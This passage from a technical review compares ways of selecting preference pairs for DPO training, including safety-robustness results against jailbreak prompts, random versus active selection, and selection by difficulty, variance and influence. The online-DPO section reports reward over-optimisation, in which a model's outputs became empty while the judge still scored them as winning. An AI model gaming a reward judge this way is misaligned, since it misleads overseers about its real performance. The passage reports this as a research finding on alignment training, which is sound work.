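The experiments are much more encouraging than the theory. Zhang and colleagues trained two small models on subsets of 10,000 and 30,000 pairs and attacked them with four sets of harmful or jailbreak prompts. Robustness is one minus the average success rate of the attacks. DOG-D is the full method, and DOG leaves out the log-determinant:

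| Training data | Llama-3.2-3B, 10,000 pairs | Llama-3.2-3B, 30,000 pairs | Gemma-3-1B, 10,000 pairs | Gemma-3-1B, 30,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.8095 | 0.8113 | 0.6788 | 0.6920 |
| k-means clustering | 0.9071 | 0.8983 | 0.7130 | 0.7485 |
| DOG | 0.9083 | 0.9608 | 0.7270 | 0.7690 |
| DOG-D | 0.9563 | 0.9657 | 0.7650 | 0.7725 |

Before preference training, robustness was 0.7460 for Llama and 0.6155 for Gemma. Training on all 259,000 pairs raised it to 0.9768 for Llama and 0.7438 for Gemma. When Llama was trained on 30,000 pairs selected by DOG-D, it achieved 95 percent of the improvement from the full pool, compared with 28 percent for 30,000 pairs selected at random.

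A model could also score well by refusing everything, so Zhang and colleagues measured refusals on 250 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. Llama refused 15.7 percent of them after training on the DOG-D subset, 16.0 percent after training on a random subset, and 16.3 percent after training on the full pool. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, barely changed.

Gemma did worse when trained on the full pool than on the DOG-D subset, and slightly worse than on the k-means subset. Here too, it would have been a mistake to select data with the aim of closely reproducing the full-data model.

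Selection was also quick, taking about 24 minutes for Llama, nearly all of it spent computing the difference vectors. Training took another 90 minutes. The 24 minutes could instead have been used to train on about 8,000 more random pairs. But increasing the random subset from 10,000 to 30,000 pairs raised robustness by only 0.002, so 8,000 more would probably not have closed the gap.

Zhang and colleagues report that greedy selection took 3.5 seconds for Llama, which is puzzling because they also say it needs on the order of Nk² operations, or about 2 × 10¹⁴ for this pool and subset. They mention that the algorithm can run on separate parts of the pool at once. If they ran it that way, it couldn't have detected duplicates that fell in different parts.

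DOG-D's advantage over random selection was smaller for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a larger model trained by adjusting a small set of added parameters. Across four tests, attacks succeeded 37 percent of the time before training, 5.3 percent after training on random pairs and 2.2 percent after training on the DOG-D subset. Random pairs thus achieved about 90 percent of the reduction that the DOG-D subset did.

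### How much of the gain comes from diversity

Judging by the difference between DOG-D and DOG, the diversity term raised robustness by 0.048 on Llama and 0.038 on Gemma with 10,000 pairs, but by only 0.005 and 0.004 with 30,000. On Llama, DOG alone accounts for about 67 percent of DOG-D's advantage over random selection with 10,000 pairs and about 97 percent with 30,000.

Most of the benefit at 30,000 pairs therefore seems to come from choosing pairs with strong features. In the examples Zhang and colleagues print for the leading anchor directions, the preferred response typically refuses a harmful request and the rejected one complies. Razin and colleagues had already found that a model learns refusal better from such pairs than from pairs in which both responses refuse.

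Other evidence suggests that diversity matters more than this comparison indicates. DOG ranks pairs by two scores, one for anchor features and one for residual features, and scales them within each dataset, which may already produce some variety. In a separate test with 30,000 pairs, setting θ to 1, so that only q counts, raised one attack's success rate from 10.5 to 25.5 percent and another's from 2.9 to 21.4 percent. Zhang and colleagues scored a third attack by keywords. On Llama, it succeeded 23.5 percent of the time with DOG and 9.0 percent with DOG-D. Diversity may be most useful for keeping a quality score from repeatedly picking the same kind of pair.

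All these results come from one random seed. When Zhang and colleagues changed the anchor dataset, individual attack rates moved by up to 1.5 percentage points, which they attribute to seed noise. The gains of 0.005 and 0.004 could easily be such noise, but the gains at 10,000 pairs are harder to explain that way. Their results table also probably contains a copying error, because one competing method has identical utility scores on both models. The method's success may not extend beyond safety data, where preferred and rejected responses usually differ sharply.

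A test of k-center selection on more varied preference data was less favourable. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, included a k-center method called DiverseEvol among their baselines. They selected 10 percent of each of four datasets, then trained a reward model and a DPO policy on each subset. The table shows reward-model accuracy on a benchmark called RewardBench and the policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, both in percent:

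| Dataset | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, k-center | Win rate, random | Win rate, k-center |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 68.8 | 69.5 | 16.6 | 17.0 |
| Skywork | 71.9 | 73.6 | 19.6 | 17.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 70.2 | 70.6 | 17.5 | 17.2 |
| RLHFlow | 73.9 | 74.9 | 18.6 | 17.5 |

K-center selection improved the reward model on every dataset but improved the policy on only one. The differences are small, and the two tasks used different base models, so the contrast may not be reliable. Still, it fits the earlier evidence that better prediction of preferences doesn't always lead to a better policy.

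### Active selection in online DPO

DOG-DPO prunes a fixed pool, whereas in online DPO the current model keeps generating new responses, and a judge labels some of them for the next update. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) asks whether choosing those response pairs carefully is better than drawing them at random.

The active method first picks the prompts on which the model's responses are least predictable. For each of these prompts, it picks the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward, the reward that DPO infers from the model's probabilities. The experiments covered four language models of up to 7 billion parameters, three kinds of data and several judges, with three seeds for each setting.

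Active selection gave no consistent gain over random selection. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of model, data and judge. When GPT-5 judged Qwen2.5-7B, the win rate against the starting model was 54.7 percent with random selection and 49.0 percent with active selection. Each cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random selection. If people supplied the labels, this extra computing time would matter less, but the developer would still need a gain to justify it.

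These results don't refute the case for diversity, because Oh and colleagues didn't test any diversity method, which they list as a limitation. They didn't test optimal design either. The active method selects pairs with large predicted differences, although comparisons with large margins provide little information under the Bradley–Terry model. ActiveDPO instead selects pairs whose reward difference is uncertain.

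Active selection seemed to help when training was unstable. Oh and colleagues also measured average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. When they trained Gemma-2B for harmlessness, random selection lowered accuracy by an average of 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another, while active selection kept the average change within 0.4 points. The spread between seeds suggests that a few runs collapsed and the others were fine. Accuracy also dropped sharply with other models, and active selection prevented some of these drops but not all. Across the 27 combinations, average accuracy fell by more than 9 points in six with random selection and in three with active selection.

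The win rate didn't reveal these collapses. In one run, Gemma-2B's responses initially averaged 206 characters, but after 500 steps all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet the judge's win rate was above 70 percent. This is an extreme case of reward over-optimisation, and it shows why a selection method needs testing on more than the judge used in training.

### Easy pairs or hard ones

Many methods for selecting preference data rank pairs by difficulty and ignore diversity. Researchers disagree about whether to keep the easy pairs or the hard ones.

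Selective DPO, a method from Gao and colleagues, favours easy pairs. It trains six reference models on random halves of the pool, measures each pair's loss with models that didn't train on it, and keeps the half of UltraFeedback with the lowest loss. On AlpacaEval 2, this raised Llama-3-8B's length-controlled win rate from 18.2 percent with all the data to 24.9 percent. Training the six reference models takes as much computation as three runs on the full data.

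"Principled Data Selection for Alignment" introduces Selective DPO, which leaves out the hardest preference pairs, and argues that these pairs exceed the model's capacity. Reversing the labels of the hardest 40 percent didn't prevent the decline in performance from training on them, so wrong labels are probably not the main reason. In a test with a smaller dataset, the best share of pairs to keep rose from 64 percent for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81 percent for one with 14 billion. Models trained with Selective DPO also tend to produce longer responses, which may explain part of their gain in raw win rate.

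Qi and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They ranked pairs by the implicit reward gap, which is the DPO margin under an existing DPO model, and kept the 10 percent with the smallest gap. On Skywork, this gave a length-controlled win rate of 20.6 percent, compared with 19.6 percent for random selection and 18.1 percent for the full data. It also beat random selection on the other three datasets.

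Qi and colleagues' theoretical argument doesn't quite match their method. They point out that, among pairs with a gap of at least zero, those near zero get the largest weight in the DPO gradient. But they rank by the signed gap, so pairs with negative gaps come first, even though they call such gaps undesirable. If a tenth of the pool has negative gaps, the existing model orders every selected pair wrongly.

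They also tested Selective DPO, which at best tied with random selection on length-controlled win rate. However, they kept only 10 percent of the pairs, and Gao and colleagues had found that keeping too few pairs leaves only the simplest examples.

A third group found that pairs with negative gaps can do serious damage. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, trained Llama-3.2-3B on 2,000 pairs chosen in different ways. The table gives win rates, in percent, as judged by GPT-4:

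| Selected pairs | TL;DR summaries | HH dialogues | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| Most negative implicit gap | 19.8 | 32.0 | 37.0 |
| Implicit gap near zero | 43.0 | 81.3 | 77.1 |
| Most positive implicit gap | 30.8 | 92.3 | 89.8 |
| Combined margin | 83.3 | 90.3 | 91.7 |
| All data | 36.8 | 92.0 | 81.0 |

The conflict with Qi and colleagues may come from the use of different models to measure the gap. Deng and colleagues used a small model trained on 2,000 pairs from the same dataset, so a very negative gap may indicate a label that contradicts the rest of the data. Qi and colleagues used a stronger model with different preference training, for which a negative gap may more often indicate a pair worth learning from. The two groups also trained different models and kept different shares of the data.

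The combined margin is the method that Deng and colleagues propose. It turns the implicit gap and a separate reward model's gap into probabilities p₁ and p₂ that the label is correct, then combines them:

p = p₁p₂ / ( p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) )

The method prefers pairs on which both measures agree, since two values of 0.7 give 0.84, while 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.69. Trained on the 10 percent of UltraFeedback that the method selected, Llama-3-8B reached a length-controlled win rate of 19.5 percent, compared with 12.3 percent for random selection and 17.3 percent for all the data.

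In theory, the method works because noisy labels shrink the estimated rewards and selecting large margins inflates them again. The same inflation can erase a minority's votes, as in the earlier example where a 73–27 split became 73–0. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that training on separable data then needs regularisation or early stopping.

In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, a study for ICLR 2026, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues assumed access to an oracle, a reward model that gives the true rewards. This let them separate difficulty from errors in measuring it. Easy pairs, those with a large gap between their true rewards, consistently produced better models than hard pairs, especially when the base model was small. The advantage remained when they added noise to the rewards. Training on the easiest 20 percent of pairs often matched or exceeded training on the full dataset.

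This is good evidence for selecting easy pairs when their rewards are reliable. It may not fully isolate the effect of difficulty, because pairs with a large gap could also contain better preferred responses, which Pan and colleagues found important for DPO. A developer without an oracle also can't tell from this result whether a small measured gap means a difficult comparison, a wrong label or a disagreement between people.

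### Preference variance and influence

A prompt can also be uninformative because all the model's responses to it are about equally good. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) generate five responses per prompt and use a reward model to estimate the probability that each response beats each of the others. The variance of these probabilities is the prompt's preference variance. It is close to zero for "Are you an AI assistant?", where the responses hardly differ, and high for "How to hack a computer?", where the model refuses in some responses and complies in others.

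According to one theorem, the length of a prompt's DPO gradient is at most a constant times the cube root of its preference variance. If one response in every pair has a 90 percent chance of winning, the variance is 0.16. If the chance is 55 percent, the variance is 0.0025, which is 64 times smaller, but the bound is only 4 times smaller. The theorem gives a reason to drop prompts with very low variance, but it doesn't show that high-variance prompts have large gradients or that their gradients improve the model.

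Training on the highest-variance half of UltraFeedback gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a length-controlled win rate of 36.2 percent, compared with 34.9 percent for a random half. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 31.2 and 31.0 percent. The gains were larger on prompts from Chatbot Arena, at 2.6 and 3.4 points. In another test, the top 10 percent of UltraFeedback prompts gave a raw win rate of 37.0 percent, compared with 36.4 percent for all of them, but the test didn't include a random 10 percent for comparison. Guo and colleagues present that test as evidence that developers can save on human annotation, but Qi and colleagues classify UltraFeedback's labels as synthetic.

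Influence scores measure usefulness more directly. A pair has high influence if its gradient points in the same direction as the average gradient on a validation set, so training on the pair should also reduce the validation loss. In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the pairs with the highest influence are best by splitting 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs into thirds by influence and continuing DPO on each third.

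The middle third worked best. With the lowest third, the loss on test pairs rose. With the highest third, the loss fell at first and then rose, even though the average margin kept growing. The loss and the average margin can rise together when a model becomes very confident about a few pairs. For example, if three pairs each have a margin of 1, their average loss is 0.31. If the margins become 9, −1 and −1, the average margin rises to 2.3, but the average loss rises to 0.88.

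Computing exact influence for the 5,000 pairs took ten hours for a model with about 1 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues therefore developed an approximation that took five minutes. Selecting 50 to 64 percent of the data this way improved the average win rate over full-data training by 13.58 percent.

They also found that a pair can help one model and harm another, which implies that developers should select data separately for each model. The evidence for separate selection is mixed. Qi and colleagues found that three different selector models produced subsets of similar quality. Gao and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model did somewhat better with its own difficulty ranking than with one from a smaller model.

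The table lists the main comparison behind each rule:

| Pairs or prompts to keep | Share kept | Compared with | Diversity method included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest validation loss (Gao and colleagues) | 50% | All data | No |
| Smallest implicit gap (Qi and colleagues) | 10% | Random, all data and three other methods | Yes, k-center |
| Largest combined margin (Deng and colleagues) | 10% | Random, hard pairs, single margins and all data | No |
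| Highest preference variance (Guo and colleagues) | 50% or 10% | Random for 50%, all data for 10% | No |
| Middle influence, approximated (Zhang and colleagues) | 50–64% | All data | No |
| Largest true gap (Wibisono and colleagues) | 20% | Harder pairs and all data | No |

Training on a random subset of preference data can work better than training on the full dataset. On Skywork, DPO on a random 10 percent gave a higher win rate than DPO on all the data. A selection rule that beats the full dataset may therefore be no better than random selection.

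These rules also score each pair or prompt separately, so they can keep many near-duplicates. In the *Data-DPO* experiment, diversity had no effect by itself but greatly improved selection by a score that favoured one narrow kind of example. DOG-DPO's results with different values of θ suggest the same may be true of preference pairs. Testing this for rules based on difficulty or influence would require comparing each rule with and without a diversity term, at the same subset size.

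### Selecting to preserve general abilities

Preference training can make a model worse at tasks such as mathematics and coding, a cost that researchers call the alignment tax. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, address it with a method called BALIGN, which removes pairs that score high on a combination of three risks:

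- **Reference margin.** The starting model strongly favours one of the two responses, measured by average log-probability per token. If it already favours the preferred one, the pair teaches little. If it favours the other, correcting it may require large parameter changes.
- **Length difference.** One response is much longer than the other.
- **Similarity to general tasks.** The pair uses much the same words as a collection of general-purpose training examples, so the two may compete for the same parameters.

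The length risk arises because DPO sums log-probabilities over tokens. If training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.02 in both a preferred response of 300 tokens and a rejected one of 100, the margin before multiplying by β is 6 − 2 = 4, even though the model has learned nothing about which response is better.

Kim and colleagues tested each risk by sorting pairs into groups by that risk and training on each group separately. In the group with the smallest reference margins, general accuracy fell by 0.08 points, compared with 0.84 in the fourth group. Accuracy on preference pairs rose by 3.33 points in both. Similarity to general tasks had no clear relation to lost abilities, but the preference gain fell from 3.80 points in the least similar group to 2.61 in the fourth. Kim and colleagues report that selecting pairs by the combined score preserved general abilities without reducing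 alignment gains.

BALIGN deliberately favours one part of the pool, so a coverage guarantee would work against it. Its stated objective is the gain in preference accuracy minus the loss in general accuracy, weighted equally. A developer who mainly wants a model to refuse dangerous requests might accept a larger loss on mathematics, and would have to measure refusals separately.
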